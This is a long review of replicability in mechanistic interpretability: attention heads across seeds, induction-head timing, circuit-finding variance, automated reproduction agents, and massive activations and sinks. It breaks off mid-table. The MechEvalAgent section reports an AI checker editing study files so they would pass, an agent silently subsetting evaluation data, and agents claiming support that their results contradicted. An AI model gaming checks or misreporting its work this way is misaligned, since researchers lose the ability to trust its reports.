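The stability score has no chance baseline, and heads that have learned nothing in common can still score high. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly and a perfect 1-back head have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as prompts lengthen from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but the score would drop somewhat even for unrelated heads.

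The dip in the middle layers has a similar complication. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a run and found that those in early and late layers resemble one another, while middle-layer heads are more distinct. Attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their weight on the first token, can produce such resemblance. If all heads in a layer are nearly alike, each will have a good match in any other run, so the dip may partly reflect the variety of the middle heads. Comparing a head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads in its own layer would help separate the effect of this variety from differences between runs.

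The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads at every depth, which might explain how runs with different heads produce similar outputs. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream's stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares networks by how similar their representations of different inputs are to one another, and is unaffected by rotation. A CKA of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a cosine similarity of 0.7 between attention patterns. The comparison would need untrained networks as a baseline for both measures.

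One study measured the importance of individual heads by setting each head's output to zero and recording how much worse the model's predictions became. In later layers, heads that were less stable across runs tended to matter more. The correlations were small and noisy, but if they hold up, some of the heads that matter most to a model are among the hardest to find again in another run.

#### The effect of the optimiser

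Layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) were usually less stable. In the eight-layer models, the correlation between weight size and stability ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. Bali and colleagues therefore compared the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which adds weight decay, shrinking all weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all models without neuron blocks, and prediction quality hardly changed.

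The published training settings show that the GPT-2-small runs differed in learning rate as well as optimiser (0.00005 with Adam, 0.0001 with AdamW), so either change could have caused the improvement. The smaller models are better evidence because they used the same learning rate under both optimisers. Even in those models, weight decay might raise the score simply because smaller query weights tend to make attention more even, and even patterns resemble one another. Still, these results show that the replication rate for heads depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture.

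### Earlier work on heads and circuits during training

Interest in when heads form goes back to a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues. According to Barez and colleagues, the study found that induction heads formed in a narrow window of training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and that the models' ability to use earlier context improved abruptly in the same window.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked several kinds of attention head through the original Pythia runs. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens at most model sizes, as did successor heads, which continue sequences such as days of the week. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. They copy the name that completes a sentence, such as "Anna" in "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to".

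The heads in these roles then changed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, a head in layer 11 replaced one in layer 5 as the main successor head. Performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

To check whether the method of solving the name task had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step of the circuit passed through the expected kind of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer. They stayed stable as individual heads entered and left the circuit. Larger models used much the same method, although Pythia-160M lacked one kind of head that the others used. The roles persisted while the heads filling them changed during a single run, the same pattern that other studies find between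 runs.

### Does a shared timetable indicate a shared mechanism?

The PolyPythias share a corpus, batch size, sequence length and learning-rate schedule. Any of these could set the timing, so the agreement in timing does not show that all runs develop the same mechanism. Tigges and colleagues suggest that Pythia models may learn common tasks at similar times because they all see the same distribution of data.

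We also can't tell what a head does from when it forms, because different kinds of heads can form at the same time. In Pythia, 1-back heads, induction heads, successor heads and the heads that help with ambiguous words all appear at around 2 billion tokens.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied some of the conditions that the Pythia runs hold constant. They trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch and context sizes, added six Pythia models, and fitted an equation to the step U at which the induction score begins to rise:

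U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C the number of tokens per sequence. Its predictions correlated with the observed token counts at 0.986 over 35 models. Three seeds gave similar results in each of the six settings they repeated, and model size made no detectable difference. The equation gives these values for three settings.

| Batch and context size | Step | Tokens seen | Share of training completed |
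|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million | 5% |
| 512 × 1,024 | 780 | 0.4 billion | 41% |
| 1,024 × 2,048 (Pythia) | 390 | 0.8 billion | 0.3% |

The same kind of head can thus form after 46 million tokens or after 0.8 billion. Tigges and colleagues give a later point for Pythia, presumably in part because they do not mark the start of the rise. The figure of two billion tokens depends on Pythia's training settings, so we should expect seeds that share those settings to agree.

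The learning-rate schedule is unlikely to trigger the heads' formation. The heads form soon after the learning rate peaks in the table's first setting, well into its decline in the second, and while it is still rising in Pythia. However, Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every model they trained, so a different rate might still make the heads form earlier or later.

The training data seem to determine whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how reliably the second token followed it again. When the second token followed in only 10% of cases, induction heads never formed, however often the first token reappeared. Changing the share of natural text with repeated pairs affected how steeply the induction score rose, but had no significant effect on when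 it started rising.

No particular batch seems to set off the change either, which helps explain why seeds with different data orders agree. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training samples that most influence induction heads are spread evenly over training, and that the heads still developed when 95% of the samples in the critical window were masked. The seeds may also differ more than the public checkpoints show. The Pythia checkpoints were too far apart for *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) to follow the formation of induction heads, so the researchers had to train their own small model and save checkpoints more often.

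Changing a mechanism gives better evidence for it. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention calculation to supply information about the previous token directly, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then learned to use earlier context, which they otherwise never do, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. This is expected if induction heads can normally form only after a previous-token head has formed. Repeating the alteration in several seeds, and checking whether the transition moves by a similar amount in each, would test whether the runs share this dependence.

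## Circuits recomputed and published studies repeated

When a network is retrained, its heads can exchange roles, so a circuit found in one run may look different in the next. The circuits researchers find also vary when the weights stay the same. That variation comes entirely from the input data and the analysis, and researchers can measure it without retraining the network.

Repeating an earlier analysis can go wrong in three ways: the code does not run, a number comes out differently, or the conclusion does not hold. Only the third counts against the finding itself. If the code does not run because a file is missing, the finding is untested, and a number can change without affecting the conclusion.

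### How a circuit is found

Most methods for finding circuits treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and the blocks of neurons, and each node has an edge to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 blocks and 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

To score an edge, a researcher needs two versions of a prompt. For the name task, the clean version might be "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". The corrupted version has "Sue" in place of the second "Tom", so the text no longer favours "Anna" over "Tom". She runs the clean prompt, but along one edge she sends the value that it carries on the corrupted prompt. The score of edge e is

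S(e) = Y(clean prompt with e corrupted) − Y(clean prompt),

where Y measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. If the model normally favours "Anna" by 3.0 and favours her by only 2.2 when the edge is corrupted, the edge scores −0.8. She averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest effects. To test the resulting circuit, she corrupts all the other edges and checks whether the model still gives the same answers.

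Computing exact scores takes two passes through the model for each edge on each prompt, or about 6.5 million passes for 100 prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the scores at once. It multiplies the change in what an edge carries by the gradient, which measures how sensitive Y is to small changes at that point. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted input.

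### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much circuits change when the data or settings change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, subject–verb agreement, and a date task in which the model completes a time span with a later year.

In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact score typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For the EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has an error of about 10%. That hardly matters for a strong edge, but edges near the cut-off can have almost equal scores, so a small error can change which of them enter the circuit.

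Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement (a bootstrap) and used each one to search for a circuit. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is 1 minus the Jaccard distance that Madhyastha and Jain used for words. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 15 have 25 distinct edges between them, so they score 15/25 = 0.6. Unequal sizes lower the index, so a circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 20 scores only 0.5.

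The table gives the average overlap between bootstrap circuits, and the circuit error with its standard deviation. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Model | Task | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | 0.67 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Dates | 0.42 | 0.21 ± 0.02 |
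| Llama-3.2-1B | Names | 0.39 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |

The instruction-tuned Llama gave similar values. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for agreement meets this threshold, and that circuit consists of a single edge.

The error varied by only a few percentage points, even though many of the edges changed. But it could still be high. On the name task, Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on two thirds of the prompts.

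The error may also depend very little on which edges a circuit contains. On the name task, five of seven analysis settings gave the instruction-tuned Llama an error of exactly 0.69, with circuits of 3 to 12 edges. Those five settings fed values from a corrupted prompt into the excluded edges. The other two fed in averages and gave errors of 0.72 and 0.82. The values fed into the excluded edges therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of edges to keep. Scoring an empty circuit in the same way would show whether the selected edges contribute anything.

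Overlap was higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new prompts (0.79) or paraphrased the old ones (0.80). They infer that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording, even though individual edges vary with the sample. But newly generated prompts should normally cause about as much variation as bootstrap samples of the same size. Llama's error on the name task also fell from 0.66 to 0.15 with the new prompts, so the datasets probably differed in something other than wording, such as size or difficulty.

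Changing the analysis settings could replace almost the entire circuit. On the date task, one of the seven settings gave the instruction-tuned Llama a circuit that had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical one. That setting took the median score over prompts, while the setting behind the most typical circuit took the sum. The two also differed in what they fed into the excluded edges.

Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the date task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, according to the paper's list of frequencies, though the number in a caption is seven. The Jaccard index gives a rarely selected edge the same weight as one of these four, so the average can be low even when a small core of edges is stable.

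### Seven analytic choices and the conclusions they lead to

A change in a circuit's edges matters less if researchers would still draw the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether they would for the name task in GPT-2 small. Mahale was interested in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, where a circuit-based explanation is of little use if a second competent analyst would submit a contradictory one.

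Mahale varied seven analytic choices, using options from published software, and registered his plan before running the main analysis. The options gave 18,480 combinations. One of the seven objectives for scoring edges failed every time because of a programming error, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the performance threshold and 8,279 did not.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where the behaviour is mainly located (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two randomly chosen combinations of choices led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of combinations, and "late layers, sparse" for 28.5%. Fixing any one choice removed only part of the disagreement.

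| Choice held fixed | Options | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.2% |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the values of excluded edges | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring edges | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed that selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

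None of the conclusions met Mahale's criterion, which requires at least 80% of combinations to agree even at its most lenient. The closest was a claim about which part of the input mattered most. It had only two possible values, and the more common one appeared in 72.9% of combinations.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same claim, which, judging by the counts, was "early layers, distributed". Random circuits of that size also produced only one claim, so this agreement may have little to do with the name task. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the size part of the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, against 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the behaviour is located, but not enough for analysts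 to agree reliably.

Differences in circuit size also distort the overlap figures. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, but the index for a circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 cannot exceed 0.001. Such pairs make up 18% of all comparisons.

The percentages also depend on which combinations survived. Nearly all circuits survived under one evaluation metric, but 78% were lost under another, so over half of the final set comes from a single metric. The results cover one model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

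### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

One reply is that these circuits are different samples of the same mechanism. If a network has several routes for the same information, a search for a small circuit has to pick one, and a trivial change in the data can decide which. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with 75 circuits from five Pythia models of between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

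Their main task was copying. Each prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and the model has to supply the sixth. Some sets of prompts used rare words and others common ones, but the task was the same. The researchers found circuits with ACDC, a method that starts from the full graph and removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold.

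Circuits from different frequency groups had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from repeated searches with new prompts from the same group varied almost as much, with overlaps only 0.01 to 0.03 higher.

The circuits' performance was stable even though the edges in them varied. On average, a circuit was 99% to 102% as accurate on test prompts from another sample of the same group as on those from its own sample. In models with at least 160 million parameters, edges that appeared in three or more of the five conditions (four frequency groups and a mixture) accounted for nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in only one condition also helped in the other conditions, 81% to 97% as much as in their own.

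To check that these tests could detect two distinct mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct tests confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and their circuits differed in both structure and function.

Mahale rejects the one-mechanism reply for his own circuits, because two of them tended to answer different prompts correctly. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because kappa may also be close to zero for Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits in the larger Pythia models, which share most of the edges that matter. Pairs of those circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Their average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, and at those accuracies two circuits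 with unrelated errors would agree on 79% to 92% of prompts. Mahale's smallest circuits were correct only 51% of the time, which is probably no better than guessing between two names. They do not carry out the task, so they cannot be alternative versions of its mechanism.

Another difference is that Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and chose settings that gave working circuits, whereas Mahale varied the method and kept many circuits that barely worked. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried another method, EAP-IG, with the same number of edges, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. The evidence therefore supports the reply for working circuits found with one method, but not for every circuit that a published method produces.

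The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this difference. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. For the connections common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, this method gave accuracy 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the selected connections. Two laboratories that evaluate the same circuit differently could therefore report very different scores.

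### Automated checks of whole studies

*The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, a system that checks studies by running their code as well as reading them. Its agents, built on the coding assistant Claude Code, answer yes-or-no questions in three areas. They assess coherence by checking whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the study reports its uncertainty. They assess reproducibility by checking whether the code runs and whether another agent, without access to the final report, gets results within 5% of the original and reaches the same conclusions. They assess generalisability by looking for at least one new model and one new input on which the finding holds.

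The test covered 30 studies in mechanistic interpretability. In ten, an AI agent tried to repeat a known result, and in another ten it investigated an open question. Humans wrote the remaining ten, which included Gurnee and colleagues' study of universal neurons. Over 90% of the 30 studies had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

These rates make the studies look worse than they are. MechEvalAgent evaluated each study three times and failed an item if any of the three verdicts was negative. If each study had ten items and each item failed independently 25% of the time, 94% of studies would have at least one failure. The human-written studies passed 79% of their items on average, and the agent-made ones about 75%. Some items, such as whether the code repeats itself, also have no bearing on the results. The most common failure was a lack of error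 bars or statistical tests, which affected all 20 agent-made studies and four of the human-written ones.

Some studies had broken or missing code. A notebook for a study of how language models track characters' beliefs would not open because of a formatting error. A project on erasing concepts from models lacked the code for two experiments described in its paper. Neither problem shows that the reported results are wrong.

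The circuit whose score rose from 0.66 to 0.72 came from an AI agent's repeat of a published study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms. The agent scored the circuit on only the first 20 examples and did not report this, while MechEvalAgent used the full dataset. If the score is a correlation over those 20 examples, its standard error is about 0.13, so a change of 0.06 is unremarkable. The original and recomputed circuits overlapped and the new score was higher, which gives no reason to doubt the conclusion about the circuit, but the agent should have disclosed its choice of examples.

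Other conclusions contradicted the agents' own results. One agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" a known circuit for the name task, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's normal preference for the right name. Another proposed a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but disabling it had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. The paper suggests that research agents may repeat conclusions they remember from published work, regardless of their experimental results.

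MechEvalAgent's verdicts need checking too. The system found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts identified in the 30 studies, and it reported 51 others. Only one expert reviewed each study, and all the experts had co-written the paper, so there is little independent confirmation of the additional failures. In early tests, the system sometimes edited a study's files so that it would pass. The generalisability check is lenient, because the system has up to three attempts and needs only one successful example. The experts considered some checks too superficial, such as one that tested only whether early layers had a similar function in a second model.

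### A comparison of AI systems on 16 papers

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, compared three AI systems by having them reproduce experiments from 16 published papers. They tested Claude Code, an earlier system called AI-Scientist and their own system, Mechanist. Mechanist has access to 32 standard methods for analysing and altering networks, and a separate agent checks its results. Human experts and a language model, Claude Opus 5, independently judged how reliably each system carried out the experiments, and Mechanist did best.

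The judges can establish whether a system ran the intended experiment, whether its numbers match those in the paper, and whether its conclusion follows from its numbers. These checks alone don't show whether the original finding is true, because a reproduction may fail through the system's own error or succeed by repeating a mistake in the original method. If a language model's training data included the published result, this may also bias its analysis towards that result.

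Close agreement between the human and automatic judges would show that they apply similar standards, but both could still miss the same error. Claude Opus 5 also comes from the developer of Claude Code, one of the systems compared, so the human ratings are more independent. The comparison ranks the three systems, but a high score does not show how many of the 16 findings would hold in newly trained networks.

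One of Mechanist's own discoveries is a head in layer 4 of Pythia-1B that appears to help the model report what someone else believes. Disabling this head cut accuracy on questions about that person's beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34 but left accuracy on questions about the facts at 0.71. It is not known whether a similar head forms in other runs. Finding out would require new training runs, because the PolyPythias do not include a model of this size.

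## Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations are easier to locate in a new run than most neurons, features or heads. In many transformers, a few channels of one token, usually the first in the text, hold values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical activation. The same token is often an attention sink, meaning it receives much of the attention although it carries little content. Nearly all language models trained in the usual way develop both, but the channels with the large values differ between runs.

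*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a value as massive if it is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median absolute value in its layer. Small models show the same pattern at lower values. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) followed a model with 51 million parameters whose largest value reached only about 400 times the median. They therefore dropped the thresholds and used the largest value at the sink token, in the layer where its ratio to the median is highest.

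Every network has a largest value, so this rule always finds a "massive activation." To check whether the largest values stand apart from the rest, McClendon and colleagues sort the channels by size, divide each of the top 15 by the next, and call the largest quotient the isolation. For the values 900, 800, 50 and 45, the isolation is 800 / 50 = 16. In Pythia-410M, isolation rose from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. In the 51M model it stayed low, so that model's "massive activation" is only the largest value in a gradual range.

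### Why softmax attention needs somewhere to put surplus weight

An attention head computes a score s for each token it can see and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. This is a problem for an induction head, for example, when the text contains no repetition to continue. If 100 tokens have equal scores, the head mixes 1% of the information from each into the current vector. If the first token's score is 7 higher than the others, that token receives 92% of the weight. The head then adds almost nothing, as long as the information it takes from the first token is close to zero. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe this as a way for heads to skip their contribution.

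Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* why a massive activation makes it easy for attention heads to give the first token a high score. Suppose the token's vector has 512 channels, one holding 1,000 and the others holding values of size 1. Normalisation before the attention heads divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, about 44, so the large channel becomes 22.6 and the others shrink to 0.02. Almost nothing specific to the token remains, so the heads receive nearly the same vector whatever the first token is and can learn to give it a high score.

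### How widely the pattern recurs

Sun and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters by placing each vocabulary token at the start of a text. In every model, 98.4% to 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did at later positions. The massive activations appeared in one or two early blocks and vanished near the end of the network, where blocks added values of the opposite sign.

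Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to one layer per model, such as layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that they build up in more than one stage in Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B. Their models ranged from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, and the overall pattern was similar on mathematics, code and web text. The pattern arises differently in Gemma 7B, where the first token has a large vector from the start and early layers shrink the vectors of the other tokens.

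The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector does not depend on anything that follows. If every text begins with the same special marker, the marker's vector is therefore identical in all of them, which makes agreement between texts less informative than it seems. Qwen3-4B uses no such marker, and Shi and colleagues still found nearly the same direction for the first token across different inputs. Together with the vocabulary test, this shows that the agreement does not depend on a shared first word.

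Agreement between Llama, Qwen and Pythia is also limited evidence, because these model families share much of their design and training recipe. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report massive activations in image classifiers, including two kinds without attention heads. Surplus attention therefore cannot be the only cause. They propose that large values move a network's internal vectors away from the points at which neurons switch on or off, so that small changes to the input have less effect. In a small GPT, zeroing the four largest activations cut accuracy from 63% to 26%, while zeroing four random ones made almost no difference.

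### One large token and the entropy of a layer

In the middle layers of many language models, the token vectors seem to occupy very few directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that a massive first token is enough to produce this result. They stack the vectors of a text into a matrix X, with one row per token, and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The entropy is

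H = −Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j = σ_j² / Σ σ_k².

H is high if the vectors spread evenly over many directions and close to 0 if one direction dominates. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and c = M/R. The study proves that

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1),

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first.

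Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 100 other tokens have vectors of length 10. Then M is 1,000,000, R is 10,000 and c is 100. Even if α is 0, the first direction accounts for at least 99% of the total. The entropy is then at most 0.15 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for 101 evenly used directions. The bound holds even if the other 100 vectors are all perpendicular to one another.

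In the models tested, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector correlated at −0.9 on average with changes in entropy, and at 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first block of neurons adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. In some other models, the sinks persisted even though the entropy no longer fell.

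When an entropy curve replicates across runs, the agreement may reflect a massive activation on the first token rather than the content of the text. Rotating the residual stream leaves the entropy H unchanged, so runs are easy to compare, but two runs with such a first token will both show the drop in entropy. Recomputing H without that token would show whether the other vectors are compressed as well.

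### Different channels in each run

McClendon and colleagues list the three channels with the largest values at the sink token in three runs of Pythia-410M and two runs of their own model.

| Model | Seed | Top three channels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Original | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

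No two of the Pythia runs share a channel, as would happen about 97% of the time if each of the three runs picked three of the 1,024 channels at random. The two small models share channel 399. Only about one pair in 57 would share a channel by chance, but a single pair is too little evidence that some channels are favoured. The number of sink channels, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds. Either the initial weights or the batches could be responsible for the differences between the Pythia runs.

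Within a run, the same channels rank highest from early in training onward. In Pythia-410M, the three channels that ranked highest at the end of training (step 143,000) had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000. In the 51M model, the largest value moved from channel 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. The top three channels were also the same across ten unrelated texts, though McClendon and colleagues do not name the model they used for this check. A claim about channel 357 can therefore hold for every text and almost every checkpoint in one run but fail in another.

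The channels also partly substitute for one another. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410M, zeroing any one of the three lowered attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015. Zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. These measurements used a single 256-token text.

### A ratio that can rise while the largest value falls

The usual way to follow a massive activation through training is the max-to-median ratio,

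r = (largest absolute value at the sink token) / (median absolute value at the sink token).

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), described its growth with the curve

r(t) = A e^(−κx) log x + K, where x = τt + t₀

and t is the training step. Fitted to 188 layers of the Pythia models, the curve explained 98.4% of the variance on average. McClendon and colleagues report 99.9% for one layer of their 51M model over 40,000 steps.

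The curve has five adjustable constants (A, κ, K, τ and t₀), so it could fit two runs equally well even if they differed in height and timing. Comparing the constants between seeds would be a stricter test.

The ratio of the largest value to the median can also rise while the largest value falls. If the largest value falls from 300 to 240 and the median from 1 to 0.6, the ratio rises from 300 to 400. Similarly, in the 51M model, the ratio kept rising after the largest value peaked near step 20,000 and began to decline. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about whether the massive activation in the same run is still growing if one reports the ratio and the other reports the largest value. The rise and fall is not specific to the massive activation, since 382 of 398 sizeable channels in the same layer followed this pattern.

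### Gradients at the sink token

One proposed cause lies in the training process. All later tokens can attend to the first, so the gradients from their prediction errors add up at its vector. Normalisation weakens this combined gradient in proportion to the vector's size, because a small change to a long vector hardly alters its direction. If x is the sink token's vector and rms(x) its root-mean-square size, then

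gradient at x ≤ (largest normalisation gain × gradient after normalisation) / rms(x).

A large first token therefore keeps the accumulated gradient small. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) tested this by weakening the gradient that flows back through the information copied by attention. McClendon and colleagues report that this suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

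To test which part of the vector affects the gradient at the sink token, McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time, without further training, and multiplied that gradient by rms(x). The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, and they conclude that the whole vector's size governs the gradient. But the product would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient had not responded at all, because removing the largest channel changed rms(x) by only about 5%.

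Their perturbation experiment is better evidence. In one copy of the 51M model, they doubled the weights that write to the largest channel. In another, they enlarged 16 channels together until rms(x) had grown by the same amount. After 300 more training steps, 73% of the excess had disappeared in the first copy and 71% in the second. Training appears to regulate the vector's total size in this model, regardless of which channels contribute to it. The result may not apply to fully trained Pythia models, in which a few channels are far larger than the rest.

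### Adam's scaling and weight decay

The gradient explanation concerns the vector's overall size and doesn't explain why the large values sit in single channels. If the residual stream can rotate freely, the same length could be spread over hundreds of channels. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) attributes the concentration in single channels to the Adam optimiser, after ruling out LayerNorm and limited numerical precision.

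Adam divides the average gradient of each weight by the square root of that weight's average squared gradient. On the first step, this turns the gradient (3, 4) into (1, 1). In rotated coordinates the same gradient might be (5, 0), which Adam turns into (1, 0). The same rotation turns (1, 1) into (1.4, −0.2) rather than (1, 0), so the direction of Adam's step depends on the coordinates. Plain gradient descent steps in the same direction whichever coordinates are used. Training with Adam can therefore favour individual channels even if the architecture treats them all alike, and the random initialisation can determine which ones.

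McClendon and colleagues measured how Adam's scaling affects the large channels of Pythia-410M. They compared weight decay with the growth rate that the gradient implies for the weights that write to a channel. The raw growth rate was around 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. With an approximation of Adam's scaling applied, it was above 0.01 for the large channels and near zero for random ones. Channels that later collapsed had growth rates similar to those that survived, so the measurement does not explain why only some channels keep their large values.

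They tested weight decay itself by continuing to train the 51M model from a checkpoint near its peak, with and without decay, on the same batches. The median activation kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. Decay therefore causes the fall in the median, but the massive activation was noisier and only levelled off at a constant learning rate.

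They also varied the weight decay coefficient λ from 0.05 to 0.4. The peak height was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. This relation is based on four values in one small model, but reducing decay also increased the largest activation in a much larger model. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters without weight decay, its largest activation was 12,275, compared with 3,818 with weight decay.

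### Three seeds with very different sinks

Models with the same architecture and training data can differ in the strength of their attention sinks. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained transformers with about one million parameters to look up a value among filler symbols. They measured sink mass, the average share of attention that later tokens give to the first. They trained one version with a loss that covered the answer and the prediction of every next token, and another with a loss that covered only the answer.

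| Loss computed at | Sink mass in three seeds | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 0.455, 0.089, 0.405 | 0.316 | 0.198 |
| The answer only | 0.051, 0.046, 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

The range for the answer-only models in the second row is 0.005. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the objective produces the sink and that the answer-only loss makes it stable across seeds. But measured against a suitable chance baseline, the answer-only models have practically no sink, which leaves little to vary between seeds. Rizwan and colleagues use a baseline of 1/96, or 0.01, as an even share of attention in a text of 96 tokens. This is too low because the second token can attend to only two tokens and the third to only three. A head that spreads its attention evenly therefore gives the first token a share of 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third, and so on. These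 shares average 0.044, close to the 0.046 to 0.051 found in the answer-only models.

The wide spread in the first row remains, and timing may explain it. The models trained for only 1,500 steps, and if sinks form abruptly, the single measurement at the end may have come before the change in one run and after it in the other two. The models had also barely learned the task, answering about 32% of questions correctly, compared with 25% for returning any value present in the text. Measuring the same three seeds later in training would show whether the weak sink becomes as strong as the others.

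### Architectures and training recipes without them

Sun and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter model, changing one thing at a time. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads whose attention to the first token exceeds a threshold.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
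|---|---|---|---|
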